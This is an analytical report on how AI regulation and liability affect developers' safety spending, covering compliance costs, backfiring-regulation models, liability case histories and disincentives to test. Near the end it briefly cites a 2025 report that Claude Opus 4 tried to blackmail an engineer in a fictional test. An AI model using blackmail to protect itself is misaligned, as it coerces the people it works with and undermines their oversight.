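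The estimated compliance costs would be small even if the true figures were several times higher. At an assumed $500 an hour, the first year would cost about $0.5 million to $1.4 million. That is at most 0.3 per cent of revenue for a company that only just counts as a large developer, and the leading companies earn far more. Rinehart himself estimates that a company could be fined $5 million to $15 million for breaking the law. The highest estimate of staff time equals about one and a half full-time employees, compared with the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai found at Anthropic.

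Nobody seems to have published a separate estimate for SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum finds that SB 53 covers the same developers as the RAISE Act, so the New York estimate is a reasonable guide, though probably a little high because California does not require the audits.

The most detailed cost estimate for Europe comes from The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) priced the European Parliament's draft of the duties for general-purpose models, the strictest version then under negotiation. There seems to be no estimate for the final code of practice. The analysis assumed that each model would need an extra team of five for at least three months, a paid outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system. The following table adds up its figures.

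| Size of model | Total investment | Compliance cost | Share of investment | Part of compliance cost spent on evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% | 56% |
| GPT-4 (about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% | 65% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% | 75% |

Compliance cost rises by only about 70 per cent from the smallest model to the largest, while computation rises a hundredfold. The cost is therefore close to fixed, and is proportionally smallest for the developers with the biggest models.

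The percentages slightly understate the burden of compliance, because The Future Society counted the full price of chips that a developer can reuse for later models. More importantly, safety teams get only a small part of the total investment, so a comparison with the safety budget would be more useful, but no developer publishes that budget. If safety took 3 per cent of the investment, roughly its share of staff in the Glass.ai count, compliance would equal about 2 per cent of the safety budget for the largest model, 7 per cent for GPT-4 and 45 per cent for the smallest. The cut from 60 to 55 in the capped-budget example is about 8 per cent, so the example is plausible for a model the size of GPT-4.

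But more than half of the compliance cost in every row goes on evaluations, which are mostly safety work, although three of the five people on the extra team would be operations and legal officers. The documentation and quality management cost a flat €360,000. Even a developer that took the whole cost out of its safety budget would spend a good part of that money on testing, though perhaps not the testing it would have chosen.

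Critics of the EU law often quote much higher figures, up to €400,000 per system or up to 17 per cent of development costs. *Red Teaming AI Policy* repeats both and attributes them to earlier studies. These figures needn't conflict with the Future Society's. For a company that spends €2 million adapting someone else's model for hospitals, a flat €360,000 would be 18 per cent of that budget. Paperwork that is a minor expense for a large developer could therefore be a serious burden for its customers.

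### How a rule on one firm changes another firm's safety work

The discussion so far has treated each firm's decisions separately. In practice, one company often builds a general model and another adapts it for a particular use, so a duty on either can change what the other does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a rule can reduce safety in this way even if the paperwork costs nothing.

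In their simplest model, a developer moves first and brings the technology to a safety level a. A specialist, such as a firm that makes medical software, then raises it to a final level b. The product earns revenue in proportion to b. The developer receives a share δ of this revenue and the specialist gets the rest. Their payoffs are

$$U_{\text{dev}} = \delta r b - c_0 a^2 \qquad U_{\text{spec}} = (1-\delta) r b - c_1 (b-a)^2$$

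where r is the revenue per unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety work is for each firm. The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last. A regulator may set a floor on a, on b, or on both, and either firm may refuse to take part, in which case both get nothing.

If r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally, the specialist gets half a unit of revenue for each unit of safety it adds. Its cost of adding one more unit is twice what it has already added, so it stops after adding 0.25, whatever level it started from. The developer knows this, so it expects final safety to be a + 0.25. By the same reasoning, it also invests 0.25. Final safety is 0.50, and each firm earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

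If the regulator requires only the specialist to reach 0.49, just below the product's current safety level of 0.50, the developer can invest nothing. The specialist must then do all the work, at a cost of 0.49² = 0.2401. It will agree because its half of the revenue is 0.245, which leaves a profit of 0.0049. The developer also collects 0.245 but has no costs, so its profit is 0.245, up from the 0.1875 it earned before. The rule has backfired, because the final product is less safe at 0.49 than it would be with no rule.

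By the same formulas, a developer that invests nothing earns half the floor, which exceeds 0.1875 when the floor is above 0.375. The specialist will do all the work only if the floor is no higher than 0.50. Any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 therefore reduces final safety, and the lowest of these floors reduce it most, by almost a quarter when the floor is just above 0.375.

The table below shows several floors, with the revenue shares held at one half.

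| Floor on developer | Floor on specialist | Developer invests | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| none | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| none | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| none | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| none | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

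A floor of 0.60 on the specialist makes the product safer than it would be with no rule, yet the developer invests far less than before, just enough to keep the specialist from walking away. The developer's investment stays below 0.25 until the floor reaches about 0.93. In this range the developer could truthfully say that the rule had cut its safety investment, even though the product was safer.

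Floors on both firms can reverse the result. If the developer must reach 0.50 and the specialist 1.00, final safety doubles, and each firm's payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The firms could not achieve this through voluntary promises, because the specialist would gain by going back to adding 0.25 once the developer had finished, and the developer, expecting this, would not keep its own promise. The rule makes both promises binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may explain why some companies ask for regulation, and note that both firms would be willing to pay for such a rule.

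Regulating both firms can still reduce safety if the floors are low. With a floor of 0.10 on the developer and 0.45 on the specialist, the developer invests only the minimum and final safety falls to 0.45. But if the developer must invest at least the 0.25 it would have chosen without regulation, the specialist adds at least another 0.25, so final safety can't fall below 0.50. In a revised version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues report that a rule that applies only to the developer never backfires.

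Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the specialist backfires in every game of this form where the firms share revenue. The range of harmful floors grows with the developer's share. Floors between 0.45 and 0.50 backfire when the developer gets a fifth of the revenue, and the range starts at about 0.30 when it gets four-fifths.

Renegotiation makes a bigger difference. In their own analysis of the 0.49 floor, Laufer and colleagues let the firms agree on new revenue shares after the rule arrives, choosing the split that maximizes joint profit. The developer then takes almost 88 per cent of the revenue and invests 0.245, barely less than it did with no rule. Final safety is still 0.49. So the rule backfires either way, but in this example the developer stops all its safety work only if the firms can't reopen their contract.

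In a fuller version of the game, both firms can also invest in a second quality, performance. Laufer and colleagues find that some rules backfire whenever both firms would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. If the market paid for no safety, a weak rule would have no safety investment to displace. This limits how well the model applies to rare catastrophes, since customers pay developers little to prevent them. A developer may still work on preventing them out of conviction or fear for its reputation, but the model includes neither motive.

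### Why Tsoy's model does not backfire

In Tsoy's model, where one provider serves several competing businesses, a safety floor on the businesses never causes the provider to invest less. Tsoy points to differences in costs and competition, but the equations also allow a more specific explanation based on how the businesses respond and how the provider gets paid.

In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the specialist adds a fixed amount of safety to whatever it receives. If the developer does less, the final product is less safe and both firms lose revenue, which gives the developer a reason to invest in safety. A floor removes that reason, because the specialist must now fill the gap. In Tsoy's model, the businesses fill the gap even without a rule, because each has a target for total safety training and adds whatever is needed to reach it. A floor below the target changes nothing, since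 the provider could already count on the businesses to make up any shortfall.

The contrast comes from different assumptions about how costs and benefits change with each added unit. Tsoy assumes that every unit of training costs the same but prevents fewer accidents than the last, so a business stops at a certain total amount of training. Laufer and colleagues assume that each unit of safety earns the same revenue but costs more than the last, so the specialist stops after a certain amount of its own work.

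Tsoy's provider does safety work, even though its customers would make up for any it left undone, because the work saves them money and the provider can charge for part of the saving. It invests before it bargains over fees, so a safer AI model earns it a higher fee. In the other economic model, the developer receives a share of revenue and nothing for lowering the specialist's costs.

Suppose, with made-up numbers that fit Tsoy's formulas, that a provider sells to 80 businesses for a flat subscription and each business wants 100 units of safety training. The provider's training is less relevant to any one business than the business's own, so n units from the provider count as only √n. Every unit costs 1 to produce, and bargaining gives the provider half of what it saves its customers. The provider will do 400 units, which count as 20, so each business will add 80. One more unit from the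 provider would then save each business a fortieth of a unit, or 2 units across all 80. The provider would collect half of that saving, which is 1 and just covers the cost of the extra unit.

If the regulator requires a total of 90, nobody changes anything. If it requires 120, each business raises its own contribution from 80 units to 100, and the provider stays at 400. If the regulator instead requires the provider to do 900 units, these count as 30 toward the total, up from 20, and each business cuts its own training from 80 to 70. The provider spends 500 more and the businesses together spend 800 less, so total safety spending falls by 300. A business could then truthfully say that the rule had lowered its safety budget, even though every product is as safe as before.

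Under very strict rules, firms in Tsoy's model may still leave the market or stop using the AI system. In the example, if using the system saves each business 200 and the regulator demands a total of 250 units, a business would have to buy 230 units itself and would lose money by using it. Very high floors have the same effect in the other model, where both firms give up once the specialist's floor passes 2. Strict rules also reduce profits well before any firm leaves, so a company can have a good commercial reason to oppose a rule that would increase its safety work.

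Neither model is clearly more realistic. A hospital that tests a chatbot until it meets the hospital's own standard behaves like one of Tsoy's businesses. A small app maker that pays a list price for access can't pay the developer extra to take on some of its safety work, a case closer to Laufer and colleagues' model. Both papers focus on a single provider. If there were several, a specialist whose profit had fallen from 0.1875 to 0.0049 would look for a developer that did more of the work, so competition would probably limit the free-riding. Tsoy also assumes that the businesses are alike and that access to AI doesn't let one of them drive out the others. No one has tested either model against data on what companies spend.

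### Which rules the backfiring argument fits

A developer could cite Laufer and colleagues as proof that safety rules may reduce safety investment, but the result would support that claim only for rules that put a duty on the companies that use a model and require little or nothing of the company that built it. Safety investment would actually fall under such a rule, but the government could prevent this by also setting a minimum safety requirement for the developer.

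The main American laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, already place obligations only on model developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the think tank CSIS. Companies that use other firms' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers under the New York law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Both laws require plans and reports more than a measured level of safety, so they don't exactly match the minimum safety levels in the theoretical model. But their duties do fall on the firm whose safety work the model predicts would otherwise decline.

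Some developers and trade groups have asked governments to do the opposite, regulating the uses of AI and leaving general AI models alone. There can be good reasons for this, since an AI model's danger often depends on how people use it, and a strict enough minimum safety standard for the specialist does make the final product safer. Still, a company that asks for duties on users while warning that duties on developers would reduce safety work is claiming the reverse of the theoretical model's result.

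The payoffs also show who would object. With a floor of 0.49 on the specialist, the developer's payoff rises by about 30 per cent and the specialist loses nearly all of its own. Laufer and colleagues observe that regulating specialists alone often leaves the developer better off, because it can use the rule to gain at their expense. A developer that expected to cut its safety work because of the rule would have no reason to oppose it, and some reason to keep quiet about its plans. A warning about such cuts would be more believable from the specialists, who would have to do the work the developer dropped.

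## How the size of liability changes safety research

A compliance duty costs a developer about the same whether or not its product hurts anyone, but under liability a careful firm pays less because it has fewer accidents. Economists therefore expect liability to increase safety work in most cases, especially when the victims are strangers who can't punish the firm by taking their business elsewhere. But if liability grows large enough, a firm may prefer to stop selling the product, which would also end its safety work on that product.

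### More care, then withdrawal

Suppose a firm spends s on safety, which brings the chance of an accident down to 1/(1+s). If an accident happens, the firm pays damages L. It will choose the s that minimises its total expected cost:

$$C(s) = s + \frac{L}{1+s}$$

As in the compliance example, the firm stops spending when the last unit spent reduces expected damages by one unit, so L/(1+s)² = 1, which gives s = √L − 1. When damages are 100, the firm spends 9 on safety, the chance of an accident is one in ten, and expected damages are 10, for a total cost of 19. When damages are 400, it spends 19 and expects to pay 20 in damages, for a total of 39.

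Suppose the product earns 30 before these costs. The table shows how rising damages affect a firm that can pay any judgment and a firm with assets of only 100.

| Damages | Best safety spending if the firm stays | Expected damages | Profit if it stays | Actual safety spending | Safety spending with assets of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | 5 | 21 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
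| 225 | 14 | 15 | 1 | 14 | 9 |
| 400 | 19 | 20 | −9 | 0 (it withdraws) | 9 |

The product stops being profitable when damages reach about 240. Safety spending rises until that point, then drops straight to zero as the firm leaves the market. The firm's profit shrinks much earlier, from 21 to 1, so here too it has reason to complain long before its safety work falls.

The firm with assets of 100 is judgment-proof against larger damages, so it treats damages of 400 as 100, spends 9, and stays in business. It still has a one in ten chance of causing harm of 400, so the expected harm is 40, of which its victims would bear 30 without compensation. A judgment-proof firm's decision to stay in the market may therefore be bad news.

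*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* credits a small complication to the economist T. Randolph Beard. Victims cannot collect money that a firm has already spent on safety, so safety is cheaper for a firm near bankruptcy. In the example, if the safety budget comes out of the same 100, the best level of spending rises only from 9 to about 9.05. The effect matters even less for very unlikely accidents, such as catastrophes.

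Lawsuits also bring costs that safety work can't reduce, such as the fees for defending cases that the firm wins. Like a fixed compliance cost, these unavoidable costs leave the best level of safety spending unchanged, but they can drive a firm out of the market. If they come to 12 and damages are 100, the firm's total cost rises from 19 to 31, so it withdraws. (Liability may also discourage a firm from looking for dangers, which is a separate problem.)

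### Research spending across American industry

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found a similar rise and fall in real data. They examined how research intensity (research spending relative to the size of the business) varied with the cost of liability among large American manufacturing firms in the 1980s. Liability raised research intensity by 15 per cent at the average level in their sample, but reduced it at very high levels. By their estimates, about ten industry groups were at or near the turning point in the mid-1980s.

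The link was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes. This makes sense if firms were responding to the law, because courts had become more willing to hold them responsible for faulty designs.

However, comparing firms at one point in time can't easily show whether liability affects research spending or research spending affects liability. Viscusi (2012) acknowledges this in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* He also reports that industries with fast technological change have higher liability costs relative to their sales, so research may lead to lawsuits as well as result from them. Research spending also covers every kind of improvement, so a drug company that spends more on developing a stronger painkiller looks the same in these figures as one that spends more on developing a safer one.

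Studies of changes in the law give mixed results. In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) describe their earlier finding that medical device patents fell in American states that reduced doctors' malpractice liability. Doctors who worry less about being sued have less reason to buy devices that prevent injuries, so manufacturers have less reason to invent them. This fits the rising part of the curve.

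Viscusi cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd that points the other way. They compared accidental deaths, excluding road accidents, in states that did and did not limit liability between 1981 and 2000, and associated those limits with 24,000 fewer deaths. Viscusi concludes that lower liability costs make people safer. That seems too strong, since states that limit liability may also differ from other states in ways that affect accidental deaths. But the result isn't absurd, because safer products can reach fewer people if liability makes them expensive.

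Viscusi's argument about unpredictable awards is more convincing. Punitive damages are meant to punish a firm and are paid on top of compensation to the victim. By 2008 American courts had made 100 punitive awards of at least $100 million each. A firm that can't predict which designs a jury will punish can't tell which safety measures are worth paying for. Its expected costs may rise without any clear indication of what it should change.

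### Medical implants

Suppliers did withdraw from the American market for medical implants. In the 1980s Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, used a polymer from the chemical company DuPont. The joints began to break up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients then sought compensation from DuPont, which had the money to pay.

According to Galasso and Luo, 1,605 patients and spouses brought 651 lawsuits against DuPont. Each joint contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company had earned a few thousand dollars from the joints in total. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Most of that cost was unavoidable, since DuPont had neither designed nor tested the joint.

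Silicone breast implants led to a similar wave of lawsuits against suppliers. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60 per cent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers. They had little to lose by refusing, because sales of polymers for implants were worth only 0.005 per cent of polymer sales to other industries.

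Galasso and Luo compared American patents for implants with those for other medical devices applied for between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants to see what happened to unrelated products such as heart valves. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36 per cent relative to the other devices. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. This suggests that a shortage of materials was an important cause of the decline, not just a loss of interest in implants.

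Research on the polymers themselves did not fall, even at DuPont. Galasso and Luo explain this with a simple model in which a supplier sells a material that costs nothing to make, and no customer in the risky market would pay more than 1 for it. Without liability, the supplier charges 0.50 and half the possible customers buy. If each sale brings an expected legal cost of 0.50, the price rises to 0.75 and only a quarter buy. Once the legal cost reaches 1, the supplier leaves this market but still sells to everyone else, so it has nearly as much reason as before to improve the material.

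Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects a supplier from lawsuits if it took no part in designing, testing or making the implant and the material was not defective. Within four or five years, implant patents had returned to their earlier level relative to other devices. Galasso and Luo call this only suggestive evidence of the Act's effect, because implant makers had also been finding other materials and offering to cover their suppliers' legal costs. Patenting never rose above its old level to make up for the bad years, so the research seems to have been lost rather than postponed.

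Galasso and Luo did not measure whether patients became safer or less safe. They estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, mostly in lost benefits to patients and hospitals. That estimate doesn't fully account for injuries some of the devices might have caused.

Lawsuits against the company that made the faulty product seem to do less damage to innovation. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. During a major set of lawsuits, which lasted seven years on average, the defendant was about 40 per cent less likely to apply for approval of a new device in the same category. Other firms in that category also cut back, though by less. Applications recovered soon after the lawsuits ended, and patenting and new products of other kinds did not fall.

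The devices that firms introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones. Galasso and Luo checked this using reports of deaths and injuries and by searching patents for safety features. They also used a 2008 Supreme Court ruling, which shielded the most strictly tested devices from many lawsuits, to check that litigation had caused the fall in new products. Counting only product launches would have given the false impression that liability was harming safety.

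### Childhood vaccines and small aircraft

In the early 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove several vaccine makers out of the American market. Congress then passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which limited the makers' liability and set up a fund to compensate injured people without requiring them to prove fault.

Vaccine research increased after the 1986 law limiting liability, but the increase can't all be due to that law. Galasso and Luo cite the economist Amy Finkelstein, who found in 2004 that three policy changes, including the 1986 law, were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines. The other two changes increased demand, through an official recommendation to vaccinate infants against hepatitis B and through Medicare coverage of flu vaccines.

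The law's effect on safety is harder to determine, because a count of trials doesn't measure safety. A whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects replaced the old one in the United States during the 1990s. But Japan had used a vaccine of this type since 1981, so the essential research came before the American law.

The market for small aircraft shrank even more dramatically. An encyclopedia entry by Viscusi gives the number of new planes that American makers shipped:

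| Year | Planes shipped | Share of 1978 shipments |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 17,811 | 100% |
| 1994 | 928 | 5% |
| 2003 | 2,137 | 12% |

Viscusi attributes much of the collapse to lawsuits. Victims or their families sued the manufacturer after 90 per cent of crashes, although pilot error caused 85 per cent of accidents. A manufacturer can prevent some pilot errors with better instruments, but many of these lawsuits must have been a nearly unavoidable cost.

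The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) reports that the French firm Aerospatiale dropped its plan to buy Piper Aircraft in 1991 because it couldn't get enough protection against liability. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, says that a company called Unison abandoned a new electronic ignition system for aircraft after testing a prototype. Unison said that plaintiffs had already sued it over crashes of planes that didn't carry its products, an explanation it had some interest in giving.

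In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for planes more than 18 years old. Shipments more than doubled by 2003 but stayed far below their peak, which suggests either that the limit came too late to save much of the industry or that lawsuits were only part of the trouble. It is unclear from shipments whether manufacturers went back to safety research or whether flying became safer. Manufacturers remained fully liable for newer planes, so the law probably reduced their incentive to be careful by less than a general limit on damages would have.

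In all three industries, the withdrawal that firms warn about has happened, and some business returned after Congress intervened. The evidence that safety research fell is much weaker, because patents, trials and shipments mostly measure things other than safety research.

### Whether AI developers could pay

The case that large AI developers are judgment-proof has weakened. In mid-2025, Trout considered whether Anthropic and OpenAI could survive a $20 billion liability. His sources put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion and OpenAI's valuation at $300 billion. He thought both might survive by raising more money, provided the loss did not frighten their investors. In August 2026, Reuters reported, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. The next month, it reported that OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

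Victims can't collect a company's valuation, and much of its revenue is spent on computing power. Still, $20 billion is now less than four months of revenue for Anthropic. Wealthier developers have more to lose from an accident and so more reason to prevent one, but they are also more attractive targets for lawyers, as DuPont was. Smaller developers may remain judgment-proof, and even the largest would be if an accident caused trillions of dollars of damage.

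A rich company can also move a dangerous activity into a small company. Small corporations became more common in hazardous American industries between 1967 and 1980, and Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) linked the increase to rising liability. An AI developer might similarly let a thinly funded partner sell its riskiest product, which would limit the developer's potential losses unless a court held the developer liable anyway.

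### What insurers will cover

Ordinary business insurance covers many small AI accidents. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a policy for professional errors might pay if an AI agent gives a client wrong information or puts a bug in the client's software. A general liability policy might pay if a machine that contains the agent injures someone. Brokers expect existing policies to cover most harms seen so far, including hallucinations and copyright claims. But few policies mention AI, and insurers have begun adding exclusions for it.

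Catastrophes are mostly uninsured. Standard policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payout on any single claim. Trout wants the government to require special insurance for catastrophic accidents, though he has an interest in the outcome because he works for a company that underwrites AI risks. He cites research by Judson Boomhower (2019) on oil and gas drilling, where compulsory insurance improved environmental outcomes by making companies face costs they could otherwise escape through bankruptcy.

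The effect of such a requirement on the firm in the earlier example, which has assets of 100 and could cause damage of 400, depends on whether the insurer can see how careful the firm is. If the insurer can, and sets a fair premium, the firm pays 400/(1+s) for insurance and has the same reasons for care as a firm that could pay the full 400. Its best safety spending rises from 9 to 19. But its total cost for safety and insurance also rises to 39, so it will withdraw a product that earns 30 and keep one that earns 45. If the insurer can't see how careful the firm is and charges everyone the same premium, the firm gains nothing from taking care and may spend nothing on it.

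A developer that says it can't buy insurance against a catastrophe is therefore probably right. Its product could still be profitable, because many firms bear risks they can't insure. A judgment-proof firm, which has too few assets to pay the full damages it might owe, bears only part of the risk, and its victims bear the rest.

### Laws that would expand or limit liability

The main American AI laws have little effect on what a developer would owe the people it harms. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on fines paid to the state. The fines Rinehart estimated for an early version of the New York bill are far too small to make a leading developer withdraw. Injured people must mostly rely on older law, which usually requires them to show that a company was careless or sold a defective product.

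Two 2025 US Senate bills would change developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law for defective designs or inadequate warnings. The RISE Act, from Cynthia Lummis, would protect a developer from many lawsuits when a doctor, lawyer or other professional uses its system, if the developer publishes certain technical information.

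Europe is expanding liability. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 2026, software, including AI, counts as a product. The maker of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes even if the maker was not careless. Galasso and Luo note that business groups mainly objected that the change could harm innovation and make Europe less competitive. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

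A cap on liability can help or hurt safety, depending on what the firm would do without it. Suppose the law caps damages of 400 at 100. If the product earns 30, the cap keeps the firm in the market, and the firm spends 9 on safety instead of nothing. If the product earns 45, the firm would have stayed anyway, and the cap cuts its safety spending from 19 to 9. Lawmakers can't tell which effect a cap would have unless they know what the product earns.

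Like the 1998 law on implants, the RISE Act protects the supplier of a general-purpose input when somebody else decides how to use it. But Vitek chose DuPont's polymer for a purpose DuPont knew little about, whereas an AI developer trains the behaviour a doctor relies on and often knows more about its faults than the doctor does. Protecting the developer would therefore remove a stronger incentive for care than protecting DuPont did.

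Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where what happened with implants could happen again. It could happen if a few large companies supply a technology to many small firms, the harms are hard to predict, and the small firms would go bankrupt after an accident. A developer that sells a medical start-up a few thousand dollars' worth of access to its model is in much the same position DuPont was. If the legal risk became too great, the developer would probably forbid medical uses and keep selling the model for everything else. The start-up would lose its product and its safety team, while the developer's safety research might continue almost unchanged.

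### When a warning of withdrawal is credible

A developer that predicts it would withdraw a product has to show that liability would make the product unprofitable, or nearly so. This is hard to show when the liability comes from a rare catastrophe. Suppose a product earns $1 billion a year before safety and legal costs, and a catastrophe would cost the developer $20 billion. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 each year, expected damages are $20 million a year, or 2 per cent of those earnings. Expected damages would equal the full $1 billion only if the chance were 5 per cent a year. A product that dangerous should perhaps not be on sale.

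The developer has two better arguments. Courts might make it pay for harms it did not cause, or at least make it defend itself against such claims. Or a single judgment might ruin the company, a risk that would worry its owners far more than the average cost of liability suggests. The implant and aircraft cases give some support to the first argument, and the lack of insurance supports the second. An opponent such as NetChoice, which doubts that such catastrophes will happen, has to rely heavily on the first, because it cannot easily argue that accidents it doesn't expect will ruin developers.

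These arguments need supporting figures, such as what the product earns, what similar lawsuits have cost and what insurers would charge. An insurer's quote is particularly useful because the insurer loses money if it sets the price too low. But a high quote may reflect the insurer's uncertainty about a new technology, so several quotes are better than one.

The remedy a developer asks for is also informative. If its problem is baseless lawsuits, it can ask for a law like the 1998 Act, which lets suppliers get out of such cases early but leaves them liable for defective materials. A general cap on damages would also reduce what the developer pays for accidents it could have prevented, so it would probably reduce safety spending unless the developer was about to withdraw.

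## Why a rule can discourage firms from looking for dangers

A safety test can produce evidence against the company that runs it. Suppose a developer finds that its model gives useful help with building a biological weapon, and releases it anyway. After an attack, a regulator or a victim's lawyer could use the test report to show that the developer knew of the danger. A developer that never ran the test could say it didn't know. A safety rule might therefore lead a firm to test less, even when testing is cheap. This is probably the best argument for the industry's claim, though none of the letters about SB 1047 made it openly.

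### When liability makes testing worthwhile

Whether liability discourages a firm from looking for dangers depends largely on the type of liability. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) compares how these rules affect a firm's decision to find out how dangerous its activity is. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises Shavell as finding that strict liability leads firms to learn as much as is best for society, while the effect of negligence depends on the details of the rule.

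The liability example from the previous section can show why. A firm that spends s on safety has a 1/(1+s) chance of an accident. Suppose the firm thinks an accident is equally likely to cause damage of 4 or 196. Without a test to find out which, it has to plan for the average, 100.

| | Safety spending | Expected damages | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Test shows damage of 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
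| Test shows damage of 196 | 13 | 14 | 27 |
| Average with a test | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Under strict liability, the test saves the firm 4 on average, so it will pay up to 4 for it. It has no reason to fear a bad result, because it would have to pay for the harm anyway. The public is also safer, since expected damages fall from 10 to 8. (If the test costs less than 2, the firm's total safety investment falls as well, because it no longer wastes money guarding against small accidents.)

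This works only if the firm can pay for the damage. With assets of 100, it would treat damage of 196 as a loss of 100, and the test would be worth only about 2.4. With assets of 4, it would lose the same amount in either kind of accident, so the test would be worth nothing.

A negligence rule can either discourage or encourage testing. If courts hold a firm responsible only for dangers it knew about, no firm would test, because an ignorant firm can spend nothing on safety and owe nothing, while a firm that tests must spend 7 on average to meet its duty of care. But if courts demand the care that fits the true danger, whatever the firm knew, an ignorant firm must spend 13 to be sure of avoiding liability. Testing then saves the firm 6, which is more than it saves society. This fits an argument by Kaplow and Shavell, reported by Bajtelsmit and Thistle, that negligence can make firms too eager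 to learn.

Bajtelsmit and Thistle find that insurance can make a firm prefer ignorance even when the information is free. In the example, a firm that buys full insurance at a fair price without testing has a certain total cost of 19. If it tests first, its premium depends on the result, and its total cost will be either 3 or 27. Testing lowers the average cost, but a cautious firm may still prefer the certain 19. This probably matters more to a startup that one bad result could ruin than to a company like Google.

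### Companies that preferred not to know

The case for strict liability assumes that a firm pays for the harm it causes. But victims must usually prove that the product harmed them, and they may need scientific research to do so. In *Choosing Ignorance* (1997), the American law professor Wendy Wagner argued that a manufacturer of toxic chemicals can generally avoid liability by doing no research, because neither plaintiffs nor government programmes are likely to do it instead. If the manufacturer does study its product, it may discover a long-term risk and give plaintiffs the evidence they lacked.

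Adding this problem to the example reverses the result. Suppose victims can prove their case only one time in ten without the firm's research, but always with it. A firm that doesn't test then expects to pay damages of 10 per accident instead of 100, and its total cost is about 5.3. A firm that tests still has an average cost of 15. Even a free test would be worthwhile for the firm only if victims could win at least 64 per cent of the time without the research.

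The tobacco industry is the best-documented case. In 2006 Gladys Kessler, a US federal judge, found that cigarette makers had made a "gentlemen's agreement" not to research smoking and health in their own laboratories. Philip Morris did some of this research anyway at a laboratory in Germany. Victor DeNoble, who studied nicotine in rats for Philip Morris, told Congress in 1994 that the company had closed his laboratory in 1984 because his results could hurt it in lawsuits. But cigarettes are an extreme case, because research could do little to make them safe, whereas an AI developer that finds a fault can often fix it before release.

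A more recent case is Meta, which can change its products. In September 2025, two former researchers told a US Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers had blocked or restricted research on harm to children in its virtual reality products. Meta denied this and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since 2022. The allegation and the number of approved studies could both be true, since a company can approve many studies and still block the ones that worry its lawyers most.

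Legal scholars have described the same problem in other industries. Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, argues that when the stakes are high, companies resist producing incriminating information and spend money on discrediting public research. Horvath (2026), in *Medical Device Dangers*, argues that patients, doctors, regulators and juries all make decisions about devices with less information than they could have. Horvath doubts that simple remedies, such as giving the US Food and Drug Administration more power to require clinical trials, will succeed.

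These examples support the idea that legal risk can discourage research, but they don't support leaving companies alone. The tobacco companies avoided research when no law required it. Wagner's remedy, in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), is to change liability so that companies must rigorously investigate what they have chosen not to know.

No comparable evidence seems to have emerged about an AI developer's tests for catastrophic risks. Leading developers have even published embarrassing results, such as Anthropic's 2025 report that its model Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail an engineer in a fictional test scenario. But developers faced little legal risk from such reports at the time, so the reports are weak evidence of what developers would do under a stricter law.

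The problem of proof also applies to some AI harms more than others. If a criminal uses a chatbot to plan an attack, the chat logs may show what happened even without the developer's tests. Slow damage to users' mental health would be much harder to trace, so a developer's own research could decide a lawsuit.

### When firms must publish what they find

A rule can discourage testing even if nobody sues. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, studied laws that make firms tell customers what they know about the dangers of their products. Such a law helps customers if it doesn't change how much firms know, but firms learn more when they can keep quiet about bad results.

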